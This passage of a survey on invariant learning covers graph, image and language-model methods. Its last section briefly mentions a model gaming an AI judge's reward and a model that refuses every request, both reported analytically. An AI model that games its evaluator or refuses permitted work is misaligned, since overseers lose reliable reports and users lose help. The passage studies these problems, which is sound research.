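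Chen and colleagues use what they call two-piece graphs to work out what happens if the cut is the wrong way round. The two classes are equally common, and each has its own pattern and base. A graph has the other class's pattern with probability α and, independently, the other class's base with probability β, so the pair (α, β) describes an environment. If the pattern is the stable part, only β changes between environments.

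For example, the training environments (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2) pool to (0.25, 0.15). The base is the better cue in the pooled data, so an extractor could easily mistake it for the stable part. If it does, each new graph has the label of the graph that supplied its base, and a pattern from some other graph. These new graphs form the environment (0.5, 0.15), where the pattern is useless and the base predicts the label as well as before, so training on them reinforces the mistake.

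### Two datasets that pool to the same data

These failures all come from a wrong guess, so a better guesser might seem to be the answer. Chen and colleagues prove that without further assumptions there isn't one. Their numbers give two datasets:

- In dataset A, the pattern is stable. The environments are (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3).
- In dataset B, the base is stable. The environments are (0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.2).

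The table shows how often each part matches the label when both environments are the same size.

| Parts that match the label | A, first | A, second | A, pooled | B, first | B, second | B, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 72% | 56% | 64% | 72% | 56% | 64% |
| pattern only | 8% | 24% | 16% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| base only | 18% | 14% | 16% | 8% | 24% | 16% |
| neither | 2% | 6% | 4% | 2% | 6% | 4% |

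Datasets A and B are easy to tell apart with environment labels. In A, the pattern matches the label 80% of the time in both environments, while the base matches it 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. In B, the pattern and the base swap rates. An algorithm without environment labels has only the pooled columns, which are identical for A and B. It must therefore give the same answer for both datasets, so it is wrong about one of them.

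Suppose the classifier uses the pattern, and the spurious part mismatches the label 90% of the time in a new environment. The classifier is then right 80% of the time if the data came from A and 10% if they came from B. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the probability of choosing correctly if the data came from A equals the probability of choosing wrongly if they came from B. More data doesn't help either. Inferred environments and recombined graphs are both computed from the pooled data, so neither can show whether the data came from A or B.

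### Variation sufficiency and variation consistency

Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions to make the problem solvable.

- **Variation sufficiency:** for every spurious part, at least two training environments differ in how that part relates to the label, while the stable part relates to it in the same way in both.
- **Variation consistency:** the stable part and the spurious part never predict the label equally well in any training environment.

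The first assumption rules out stable-environmental features, which would be a problem even with environment labels. The second is meant to ensure that the same part is the better cue in every environment, so that pooling can't hide which one it is. In dataset A the base is the better cue in the first environment and the worse one in the second, which breaks this rule. (The formula only requires the two strengths to differ within each environment, which A satisfies. The explanation in the paper makes the stricter reading clear.)

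But even the stricter reading isn't enough. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) had already described two datasets that satisfy it. One is the coloured digits, where shape is stable and mismatches the label 25% of the time, while colour mismatches it 20% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other. In the second dataset, MCOLOR, colour is stable with an error of 15%, and shape has errors of 20% and 30%. When the environments are pooled, both datasets have an error of 25% for shape and 15% for colour, and their joint distributions are identical. Colour is the better cue in every environment of both datasets, and the spurious feature varies in both. So both assumptions hold, but the pooled data still don't determine which feature is stable.

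Chen and colleagues write that variation consistency resolves this counterexample, but this seems to be a mistake. Resolving it requires knowing whether the stable or the spurious cue is better. Among earlier methods, CIGA assumes the stable cue is better, and DisC assumes the spurious one is. Chen and colleagues wanted a single method for both cases.

Lin and colleagues trained networks on both of their datasets, with these test accuracies:

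| Method | Environment labels | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL beats ERM by 53 points on the first dataset, the usual coloured digits, but loses to it by 62 points on the second. Someone who tested it only on the first would have concluded that environment labels are unnecessary.

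### An assistant that makes useful mistakes

The method Chen and colleagues propose, GALA (graph invariant learning assistant), starts much like EIIL. An assistant model, trained with ERM, predicts the label of every training graph. GALA then trains an extractor and a classifier together. The classifier predicts the label from the extracted part, and a contrastive loss compares the extracted parts of different graphs:

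- If two graphs have the same label but different assistant predictions, their extracted parts should have similar vectors.
- If two graphs have different labels but the same assistant prediction, their extracted parts should have dissimilar vectors.

If the assistant has learned to predict from the base, two graphs of the first kind have different bases, so the extractor can make them similar only by picking out the pattern. If the assistant makes very few mistakes, GALA repeats the graphs that the assistant got wrong. Chen and colleagues also tried clustering the assistant's vectors instead of its predictions, which often worked better on artificial graphs and worse on DrugOOD.

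The test of GALA used two-piece graphs with three classes. The table gives the accuracy on test graphs whose bases are unrelated to the label. The column headings show how strongly the pattern and the base, in that order, are associated with the label in training.

| Method | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.7 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.3% | 75.7% | 51.4% | 42.7% |
| ERM with an extractor | 83.8% | 83.1% | 53.4% | 38.3% |
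| EIIL | 77.0% | 74.3% | 51.5% | 39.7% |
| MoleOOD (infers environments) | 49.9% | 49.9% | 38.5% | 34.8% |
| GIL (infers environments) | 83.5% | 82.7% | 51.8% | 40.1% |
| GREA (recombines graphs) | 82.9% | 82.7% | 50.3% | 39.0% |
| CIGA | 84.0% | 83.2% | 57.9% | 43.6% |
| GALA | 84.3% | 83.7% | 76.4% | 72.5% |

In the first two columns, ERM does as well as GIL and GREA when it has the same kind of extractor and worse when it doesn't, so the guessed environments add little or nothing. When the base is the better cue, only GALA does well.

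GALA also does well when the pattern is the better cue, although the counterexample shows that no method can handle both cases from pooled data alone. The theorem behind GALA has a further condition, that the assistant's split separates the spurious parts, and whether it does depends on which part the assistant has learned. The experiments may also have provided extra information through the validation data, which researchers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Chen and colleagues deliberately made the base a weaker cue in the validation graphs than in the training graphs, so the validation set amounts to a second environment with its label attached. Every method was tested on the same datasets, so the comparison is still informative, but GALA's success in all four columns isn't evidence that pooled training data are enough.

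The same caution applies to the largest gain on the more realistic data, where GALA scored 68.9% and ERM 21.6% on a graph version of the coloured digits. The colours in the validation set were already reversed, as in the test set. GALA also had the best average score on each of six sets of drug molecules, beating ERM by 0.8 to 3.8 points, though some of its leads are smaller than the variation between runs.

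### Using the time or place of each example

Because of the counterexample, Lin and colleagues look for information outside the inputs and labels. Their method, ZIN, needs an auxiliary variable Z for each example, such as its collection date or location. A small network ρ sorts the examples into environments using only Z. The invariance penalty measures how much the loss would fall if each environment had its own classifier instead of a shared one. ZIN trains the model to keep the error and the penalty low, while training ρ to find the split with the largest penalty.

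For a representation that selects some of the features, and under a few technical assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds the stable features X_v if two conditions hold:

1. H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every possible ρ.
2. For every spurious feature X_s, some ρ makes H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) smaller than H(Y | X_s) by a fixed amount.

The first condition means that once the stable features are known, no split based on Z helps to predict the label. The second means that Z can expose every spurious feature. Lin and colleagues also prove that ZIN fails if either condition does not hold. EIIL assigns each training example to an environment separately, so its splits can depend on the label, which violates the first condition. The split by label described above is the extreme case.

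Choosing Z therefore requires some knowledge of how the data arose. Lin and colleagues warn against any Z that is a direct cause or effect of the label. In the coloured digits, colour is an effect of the label, so shape would fail the invariance condition if the images were split by colour. In the pooled training data, an image with shape 1 has label 1 with probability 0.94 if it is red and 0.35 if it is green. A molecule's scaffold is safe to use only if it provides no information about the label beyond what the stable part provides. Chen and colleagues object that suitable variables are often unavailable for graphs, and that one can't verify the conditions without further assumptions.

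ZIN performs well when a suitable Z exists. In a simulation, a spurious feature agreed with the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. With time as Z, ZIN's accuracy in the worst of four test environments was 85.4%, compared with 85.5% for IRM with the true environments, 57.3% for ERM and 16.8% for EIIL. On real house prices, Lin and colleagues trained on houses built up to 1950 and tested on newer ones, with the year of construction as Z. The mean squared error was 0.33 for ZIN, 0.48 for ERM and 0.45 for IRM with ten-year periods as environments.

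Two other tests illustrate the conditions. The first involved recognising smiles in photographs where smiling was correlated with gender. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% with one auxiliary attribute, no better than ERM, and 67.3% with seven, which fits the second condition. The second test involved classifying land cover from satellite data, with training outside Africa and testing in Africa. Accuracy was 66.1% with location as Z and 62.5% with climate, compared with 58.3% for ERM. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap between location and climate to the first condition, because climate helps to predict land cover such as grassland.

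### Ranking parts by how little they vary

Qiu and colleagues use no environment labels, not even guessed ones. They rely instead on their assumption from the previous section, that the stable part shifts least between environments, and treat a long output vector as a sign of a small shift. The data must still come from several environments, but nobody needs to know which graph came from which.

Their extractor scores every edge and usually keeps the top half. It minimises

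cross-entropy − 0.1 · log(length of the extracted part's vector) + 0.01 · compactness term

where the last term pushes the edge scores towards 0 or 1. The extractor and the classifier take turns training, because only the extractor has the two additional terms.

This criterion can't separate the two-piece datasets, because each pattern and each base occurs in exactly half of the graphs in every environment of A and B. Only the pairing with the labels changes. The assumption suits molecules in which a few functional groups recur in every collection while the rest of the structure varies between collections.

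Qiu and colleagues report that their method did best in 15 of 17 test settings, but an ablation suggests that the length term accounts for the smaller part of the gain over ERM. On the graph version of the coloured digits, the full method scored 55.3%, the method without the length term 49.6%, and ERM 27.8%. On one set of drug molecules, the scores were 80.5, 76.6 and 67.4, in the same order. The rest of the gain came with the extractor and its training scheme, which don't depend on the assumption about shifts.

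### Learning the spurious part first

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Graph Invariance by Harnessing Spuriosity*, work in the opposite direction. Like DivIL, their method addresses the problem that invariance methods may learn only some of the stable features. They trained networks on graphs with three stable patterns each, then removed two of the patterns from test graphs that the networks had classified correctly. One pattern is enough to determine the label, so a network that had learned all three should have stayed just as confident. On one version of the data, the typical change in confidence, measured as a distance from no change, was 0.36 for IRMv1, 0.32 for V-REx and 0.15 for their method, LIRS. They don't give a figure for ERM, so the test can't show whether the invariance penalty caused these changes.

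LIRS has three stages:

1. Train an encoder without labels so that the vectors of individual nodes share as much information as possible with the vector of the whole graph. Reverse this aim for nodes that appear to be in the stable part, so that the encoder learns mainly spurious features.
2. Within each class, cluster the graphs by these features.
3. Train the final network on the labels, with an added loss based on the clusters that is meant to remove the spurious features. Graphs that are unusual for their class count for more in this loss.

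The clustering happens within each class because a base may be equally common in several classes, and a classifier trained to predict the label from the base would then learn nothing about which base a graph has.

The first stage assumes that an encoder trained without labels picks up the spurious part. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the plain version of this training captures more of the stable part as that part gets larger. They correct for this with the reversal in stage 1, but the reversal requires an estimate of the stable part, which is what the method is supposed to find. They get the estimate from an existing explanation method for GNNs, and prove that the error in the training objective grows with the share of nodes the estimate gets wrong. As a safeguard, they apply the reversal only when removing the estimated part greatly lowers the predicted probability of the correct label.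 A spurious base would also pass this check if the network relied on that base.

The assumption is reasonable for the Motif data, where each graph is a small pattern attached to a larger base. On the version of Motif where graph size shifts, LIRS scored 75.0%, compared with 60.2% for the next-best method and 51.7% for ERM. On the molecules labelled by HIV inhibition, LIRS beat the next-best method by 0.6 points when the scaffold shifted and by 2.5 points when the size shifted.

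SCARCE, the 2026 method of Yao, Xi and colleagues, learns its representation without class labels. It still needs environments, which it gets by clustering when the dataset has none. The encoder learns to produce a vector from which each graph can be reconstructed, so the vector has to keep both the stable and the spurious part. A second network learns to predict the environment from the vector, and the encoder learns to make that prediction harder. Yao, Xi and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, this shrinks the directions that distinguish the environments instead of erasing them. If a direction shrinks to a tenth of its size, a linear classifier needs ten times the weight to use it as before, which makes the usual penalty on squared weights a hundred times higher. The classifier therefore relies more on other features.

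SCARCE assumes that the clusters differ in the spurious part. If they differ in the stable part, SCARCE shrinks that part instead. On DrugOOD, with clusters as environments, SCARCE was the best of the methods that learn without class labels in 17 of 18 settings.

In another experiment in the same paper, an ERM network's accuracy on new Motif graphs rose slowly during training, from 35.4% to 73.0%. Yet after only ten passes through the data, refitting its last layer on a sample balanced so that the base no longer predicted the label already gave 87.5%. The network had learned to recognise the patterns early but gave them too little weight. Refitting on the balanced sample corrected the weights, though balancing it required knowing that the base was the spurious part.

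## Photographs and hospital images: invariance training against ordinary training

Collections of photographs usually record where each picture came from, so researchers can test invariance methods on them without guessing the environments. On the standard collections of real images, these methods did not consistently beat ERM in a large comparison in 2020 or in experiments from October 2026. This may be because the methods enforce invariance badly, because the tests rarely contain a harmful spurious feature, or because pretrained networks already have the stable features.

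### DomainBed

By 2020, new methods for unseen environments were appearing every year, and their inventors tested them on different data with different networks. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine of them under the same conditions. Both researchers had also co-written the IRM paper. Their software, DomainBed, is named after "domain generalisation", the field's term for learning to predict in unseen environments.

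DomainBed has seven datasets. Two are artificial: Colored MNIST and a version of MNIST with digits rotated by different angles. The other five contain real pictures. In PACS, for example, the environments are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. The software trains on all but one environment and tests on the one left out, then repeats this for each environment.

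Every method has settings, such as the weight of the IRM penalty, and someone has to choose them without looking at the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to do it:

1. Set aside a fifth of the images from each training environment, and choose the network that is most accurate on them.
2. Leave out each training environment in turn, and choose the settings that work best on average in the environment left out.
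3. Choose the network that is most accurate on images from the hidden environment. This "oracle" isn't a fair test, but it indicates what a better rule might achieve.

Each rule for selecting a model assumes something about how new environments resemble the training ones, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard a method without such a rule as incomplete.

They tried 20 random settings per method and hidden environment and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives accuracies for ERM, IRM and CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across environments. The last column also includes the rotated digits, where all three score about 98%.

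| Method and selection rule | Colored MNIST | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, rule 1 | 52.0 | 85.7 | 77.4 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 67.0 |
| IRM, rule 1 | 51.8 | 84.4 | 78.1 | 66.6 | 47.9 | 35.7 | 66.0 |
| CORAL, rule 1 | 51.7 | 86.0 | 77.7 | 68.6 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 67.2 |
| ERM, oracle | 58.5 | 87.1 | 77.8 | 67.1 | 52.7 | 41.6 | 68.9 |
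| IRM, oracle | 70.2 | 84.6 | 77.1 | 67.2 | 50.9 | 36.0 | 69.2 |
| CORAL, oracle | 57.6 | 86.9 | 77.8 | 68.6 | 52.6 | 42.1 | 69.1 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets, including PACS, where the previous best was 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect this came from a larger network, careful tuning and randomly altered training images. They add that the same techniques might improve the competing methods.

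The scores on Colored MNIST are averages over three hidden environments, which makes them easy to misread. When the hidden environment has a colour error of 0.9, a network that relies on colour is right 10% of the time. When it is one of the other two, the training data include the reversed colours, so colour barely predicts the label in the pooled data. ERM therefore learns shape and is right 75% of the time. The average of 10, 75 and 75 is 53. Under rule 1, all nine methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0%, so they probably all failed in the reversed environment. Rule 1 makes this failure more likely because the images set aside have the same colours as the training images.

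With the oracle, IRM beats ERM by 12 points on Colored MNIST but trails it by an average of 1.8 points on the other six datasets. A poor selection rule can therefore hide IRM's advantage on the coloured digits, but it doesn't explain why IRM does worse than ERM on real pictures.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out a difference between the datasets that may matter more. In Colored MNIST, the environment changes how images relate to labels. The other datasets are probably close to covariate shift, where the whole image already meets both conditions of the principle.

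### Hospitals as environments

Anyone who needs to classify cartoons can label a few, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest more realistic tests, such as medical images from different hospitals. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of data from real applications, includes such a test, Camelyon17. Its images are squares 96 pixels wide, cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes, and each label indicates whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour.

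The slides come from five hospitals. *Domain adaptation using optimal transport for invariant learning using histopathology datasets* (2023) gives the size of each part:

| Part | Hospitals | Slides | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| training | 3 | 30 | 302,436 |
| validation | 1 | 10 | 34,904 |
| test | 1 | 10 | 85,054 |

The validation hospital offers a fourth way to choose settings, since it is neither a training environment nor the test environment.

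All the hospitals use the same two dyes, but *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare* (2025) notes that small differences in staining give each hospital's images a slightly different colour. Recognising the hospital from this colour doesn't help to predict the label, because the makers of the dataset chose equal numbers of tumour and normal images from each hospital. The colour therefore isn't a spurious feature in the way that grass is for cows, but it can still cause errors in combination with other features. Suppose tumours look darker than normal tissue, but one hospital uses a stronger dye. The same darkness then indicates a tumour in one hospital and normal tissue in another, so darkness fails the invariance condition. A new hospital may also have colours that never occurred in training, which is a failure of support overlap.

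Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) found in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* that all the methods they compared performed similarly on Camelyon17 when properly tuned. The dataset can't show small differences reliably, because the 85,054 test images come from only ten slides at one hospital. It is also hard to tell how much the change of hospital lowers accuracy, because the images used to measure accuracy at the training hospitals come from the same 30 slides as the training images. Some of any drop on the test images may therefore be due to new slides rather than a new hospital.

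### Results from 2025 and 2026

For real pictures, DomainBed used ResNet-50, a network that researchers train on ordinary photographs before adapting it to a task. Many newer methods start from much larger models or leave the pretrained part unchanged. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) leaves it unchanged so that differences in accuracy come from the training objective and not from better features. IRM and V-REx showed no consistent improvement on PACS, VLCS or Office-Home. The paper's method, which adapts its causal assumptions to the data, gained an average of 2.1 points on PACS, 4.2 on VLCS and 3.1 on Office-Home. The gains on PACS were mainly on stylised pictures, because the pretrained network was already close to its limit on photographs.

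At the ICML conference in 2026, a team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented *Geometric Rate–Distortion Invariance for Domain Generalization* (RDI). A network turns each image into a vector, and the vectors of one class spread out mainly in a few directions. RDI describes these directions by a low-dimensional plane for each class in each environment. It trains the network to do two things at once:

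- line up the planes that belong to the same class in different environments, and
- control the volume of the planes, so that they don't collapse and erase the differences between classes.

The team describes RDI as "competitive with strong DG baselines" on DomainBed and found that it needs both terms. Gan (2026), in the Chinese news report *新算法实现AI精准跨域判别*, writes that RDI's average accuracy is significantly higher than that of the main invariance methods. Both descriptions can be true, because the main invariance methods are not especially strong competitors, but neither shows that RDI clearly outperforms ERM.

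Planes can also line up without meeting the invariance condition. A plane, like the coding operator in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, can stay the same when the relation to the label reverses. For example, if the vectors for cows and camels point in opposite directions along one line and swap directions in a new environment, the line for each class doesn't change, but every prediction is wrong. The classification loss prevents this only in the training environments.

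### What pretraining already provides

CLIP is a common starting point for newer methods. It is trained on at least 400 million captioned images to give each image and its caption similar vectors. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the recent progress comes from this pretraining. Before any further training, they measured how similar each test image's vector was to the vector for its correct label, written as a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". They then trained the model with several leading methods on the environments not used for testing.

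The initial similarity predicted the outcome well. Accuracy was almost zero for some low-similarity images and close to perfect for high-similarity ones. It mattered much less whether the pretraining data contained a similar-looking image. Teterwak and colleagues then split five DomainBed datasets at a similarity of 0.21. Some methods did better than a model trained on the test environment itself above this value, but all of them did poorly below it, where CLIPood, a recent method, was slightly worse than a combination of older ones.

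Part of this contrast comes from how Teterwak and colleagues chose the split. They put it at 0.21 because accuracy begins to rise there, and low similarity is also a sign that an image is hard or mislabelled. They discarded images below 0.15, including 12% of VLCS, because of wrong labels, and some mislabelled images probably remain just above that cutoff. The lack of progress below the split is better evidence, since every method was tested on the same images. It suggests that training on several environments adds little where pretraining has failed.

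This supports the idea that pretrained models already have features that carry over between environments, but it doesn't show that those features are stable. CLIP could match a photograph to the word "cow" partly because of the grass. The test environments may not be new to the model either, since its pretraining data may well contain sketches and cartoons. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends either pretraining without labels or not pretraining at all, and testing in several environments.

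### Tests that a shortcut can pass

A spurious feature can still be the better predictor after its relation to the label changes. For example, the coloured digits could have a colour error of 0.22 in a new environment. Colour would be less reliable there than in either training environment, but a classifier that follows it would still be right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for one that follows shape. The classifier that follows shape is more accurate only when the colour error is above 0.25.

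Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular tests resemble the environment with an error of 0.22. They start from a pattern described in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), where models that are more accurate in familiar environments are usually more accurate in new ones too. If a test contained harmful spurious features, using them would raise accuracy in familiar environments and lower it in new ones. Salaudeen and colleagues derive exact conditions under which a change of environment reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and they show that the pattern disappears when these conditions hold. They found the pattern in most of the leading datasets they examined.

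Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that these included several image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. It also describes a case where the problem is real. Many of the collapsed lungs in a collection of X-rays appeared with a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would miss undiagnosed patients.

If Salaudeen and colleagues are right, we can learn little from ERM's results on DomainBed about how it performs on data with harmful shortcuts. The results may still be a good guide to many ordinary applications, where the new environment is no worse than those in the tests. DomainBed's overall average makes the problem harder to see, because only one of the three hidden environments in Colored MNIST reverses the colours unexpectedly, and it makes up one twenty-first of that average.

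A single test environment can hide the same problem. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of images on which the usual pattern reverses. Some of these groups contained more than half of the test set. In an example from MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity. A search through enough images will find some reversals by chance, but these groups are more convincing because their images share a recognisable feature, as these patients' X-rays do.

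Some researchers do not want such reversals in a benchmark. *NICO++* (2023) describes a large image collection and counts it as a strength that the environments differ greatly in their images but very little in how labels depend on images. Such a dataset is a good test of how models handle unfamiliar pictures, but a poor test of invariance methods, because the difference between its environments is close to covariate shift.

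The remaining explanation is that invariance methods enforce the condition badly. The IRM penalty, for example, can do so when errors cancel or a network memorises its training data. The experiment with an unchanged pretrained network is some evidence that memorisation isn't the whole explanation, because such a network has less freedom to fit individual images. The best way to tell these explanations apart is to test the methods on real images with a known, harmful shortcut. If the benchmarks are at fault, a well-tuned invariance method should beat ERM on those images. If it doesn't, the method is more likely to be the problem. Salaudeen and colleagues list the few existing datasets that meet their conditions and suggest finding more by looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

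### Readjusting spurious features

Even a method that enforced invariance perfectly would discard useful information. In the test environment of the coloured digits, shape gives an accuracy of 75%, but a classifier that knew the colours had reversed could reach 90%. Eastwood and colleagues show how to gain this information from unlabelled images. Their method, stable feature boosting (SFB), has five steps:

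1. On the training environments, learn a stable predictor and a separate set of spurious features. SFB uses the IRM penalty for the first and a second penalty to keep the two sets independent given the label.
2. In the new environment, use the stable predictor to give every image a provisional label, or pseudo-label.
3. Train a new classifier to predict the pseudo-labels from the spurious features alone.
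4. Correct this classifier for the errors in the pseudo-labels.
5. Combine it with the stable predictor.

The third step leaves out the stable features because they already predict the pseudo-labels perfectly, so a classifier given them would learn nothing about colour.

For the correction, let X_S be the stable features, X_U the spurious ones and Ŷ the pseudo-label. Let ε₀ and ε₁ be the probabilities that Ŷ is right when the true label is 0 and 1. Then

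P(Y=1 | X_U) = (P(Ŷ=1 | X_U) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

On the coloured digits, an image gets pseudo-label 1 with probability 0.75 if its shape is 1 and 0.25 if its shape is 0. For either true label, the shape matches the label with probability 0.75, so ε₀ and ε₁ are both 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. SFB can estimate these values without true labels because they depend only on the stable predictor and on how common each shape is.

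In the test environment, 10% of red digits have label 1, and 40% have pseudo-label 1. The formula converts 0.40 to (0.40 + 0.625 − 1) / 0.25 = 0.10, the correct value. The last step multiplies the odds from shape by the odds from colour and divides by the overall odds of label 1. For a red digit with shape 1, this gives the true probability of 0.25. SFB computes this without any labels from the test environment.

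The calculation needs the stable and spurious features to be independent given the label within each environment:

X_S ⊥ X_U | (Y, E)

If this holds, the errors in the pseudo-labels are equally common among red and green digits with the same label, so one correction works for both. It holds for the coloured digits because the colour depends only on the label. For an example where it fails, let the stable feature X_S and the unstable feature X_U be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. In one environment, the label is 1 only when both features are 1. In another, it is 1 only when X_S is 1 and X_U is 0. X_S has the same relation to the label in both environments, and the unlabelled data have the same distribution, so no method can learn from them how to use X_U.

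The stable predictor must also be better than chance and give accurate probabilities. It can be very weak, but the weaker it is, the more unlabelled data SFB needs. Eastwood and colleagues measure the efficiency of unlabelled data relative to true labels as ε₀ + ε₁ − 1. This is 0.25 for the coloured digits, so about four unlabelled images are worth one labelled image.

The tests of SFB used two image datasets and two artificial datasets, one that satisfies the independence assumption and one that violates it. The PACS figures are averages over its four environments.

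| Method | Assumption holds | Assumption violated | Colored MNIST | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.9% | 11.6% | 27.9% | 78.0% |
| IRM | 74.9% | 69.6% | 69.7% | 78.3% |
| SFB without readjustment | 74.7% | 74.9% | 70.6% | 78.8% |
| SFB | 89.2% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 81.2% |

On the artificial data and the coloured digits, SFB comes close to 90%, the best possible result using both features. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that it succeeded on the second dataset because the violation was weak in the test environment, or because a weaker assumption is enough. Their choice of settings may also have helped, because they made it in a validation environment where the spurious feature matched the label 20% of the time, close to the 10% in the test environment.

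The gain on PACS is smaller but more interesting, because nobody designed those pictures to satisfy the assumption. SFB has an advantage over ERM and IRM because it uses unlabelled images from the test environment. That alone doesn't explain the gain, since the averages for ERM and IRM fell slightly when they were trained further on their own pseudo-labels. But DomainBed's ERM scored 85.7% on PACS and beat SFB's result in each of the four environments. The two studies have different setups, so this isn't a direct comparison of the methods, but it shows that the choice of network and training procedure can matter more than whether a method readjusts its spurious features.

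## Language models: invariance across prompts and contexts

The two conditions apply to language models as well as classifiers. The input X is a prompt, and the label Y is the correct answer or the answer people prefer. An environment can be a phrasing, a context such as a persona or an earlier conversation, or a domain such as medicine. Sufficiency means nothing in the prompt beyond Φ(X) helps determine the answer, and invariance means the answer has the same relation to Φ(X) in all these environments.

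When someone asks how much of a drug to give an 80 kg patient at 5 mg per kilogram, a good representation keeps the two numbers and drops the tone of the question. But the answer to "Which side of the road should I drive on?" differs between Britain and France, so Φ(X) has to include the country. Treating a set of contexts as environments therefore assumes that the differences between them shouldn't affect the answer.

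### Consistent answers and correct answers

The simplest test is to ask the same thing in several ways and see whether the answer stays the same. A model that refuses every request passes this test, even if it should help with half of them. Its behaviour corresponds to a constant Φ, which is invariant across phrasings but not sufficient, as with the coloured digits. If the environments were instead domains with different shares of acceptable requests, the constant would also fail the invariance condition, even though the model's answers would still be consistent.

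A better test requires correct answers to every variant of a prompt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 136 families of four elementary prompts, each with an original and three variants. The variants may rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout of a picture. The correct answer can differ within a family, so repeating one answer doesn't help. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but the probability of getting all sixteen attempts at a family right, four on each prompt, averaged only 85.8%.

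If errors were independent, a model with 98% accuracy would get all sixteen right 72% of the time. The reported figure is higher, which means the errors are concentrated in certain prompts. The benchmark probably overstates how often everyday rewording causes mistakes, because it includes only prompts that made at least one model fail. Wording may not be the main problem either, since 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception.

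More consistent models can even make more mistakes. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested the consistency of ten models by asking each to produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. For example, a model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, and then answer the new question. In a clinical test, the more consistent models also reproduced more physician-confirmed errors, even after controlling for benchmark performance. Ten models are too few to show that consistency causes mistakes, but the result makes sense because a model that applies the same wrong rule both times will be consistent.

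### Anchor invariance regularization

Another problem in training for consistency is that feedback is more reliable for some prompts than for others. A program can check the answer to a multiple-choice question, but open-ended answers usually need a score from another language model, which may be noisy or easy to game. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026; not the DivIL team) address this with anchor invariance regularization (AIR) in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*. For each task, they write several prompts with the same intent. The prompts with checkable answers are the anchors, and AIR pulls the open-ended variants towards them.

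The obvious starting point is V-REx, which penalises differences in error between environments. For one anchor context a and one open-ended context o, its loss is

L = ½(R_a + R_o) + (λ/4)(R_a − R_o)²

where R is the average risk, meaning the negative of the expected reward. To see why this can do harm, treat R as an error rate, with R_a = 0.1, R_o = 0.5 and λ = 10. The loss is 0.70. If the model gets worse at the anchor until R_a is 0.4, the loss falls to 0.475, although nothing has improved. Getting better at the open-ended prompts would lower the loss further, but that may be much harder.

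The derivative of L with respect to R_a is

½ − (λ/2)(R_o − R_a)

which is negative whenever λ is larger than 1/(R_o − R_a), or 2.5 in this example. Wang and colleagues prove that above this threshold, some change to the model's parameters lowers the loss while making the anchor worse, provided that the gradients of the two risks don't lie along the same line.

AIR replaces the symmetric penalty with

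Ω = sum over open-ended contexts c of (R_c − sg[R_a])²

Here sg stands for "stop-gradient", which means that the training program treats the current value of R_a as a constant when it computes the gradient. The penalty's gradient then comes only from the open-ended contexts, so the penalty no longer rewards a worse anchor. The anchor's performance can still change because all the prompts share the same parameters.

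The penalty also lowers the open-ended score when that score is higher than the anchor's, on the assumption that the model is gaming the judge. This is a useful safeguard if the assumption is right, but it would also penalise a model that really is better at the open-ended form.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B on safety, moral reasoning and mathematics. Their main baseline was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which a model got every variant right. For the new prompts, they used different models and procedures to write the variants.

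| Method | Safety, familiar | Moral, familiar | Maths, familiar | Safety, new | Moral, new | Maths, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.2 | 34.3 | 64.6 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 40.7 |
| GRPO + V-REx | 35.4 | 7.2 | 60.7 | 8.8 | 3.7 | 42.5 |
| GRPO + AIR | 84.6 | 59.9 | 63.7 | 60.8 | 47.8 | 61.1 |

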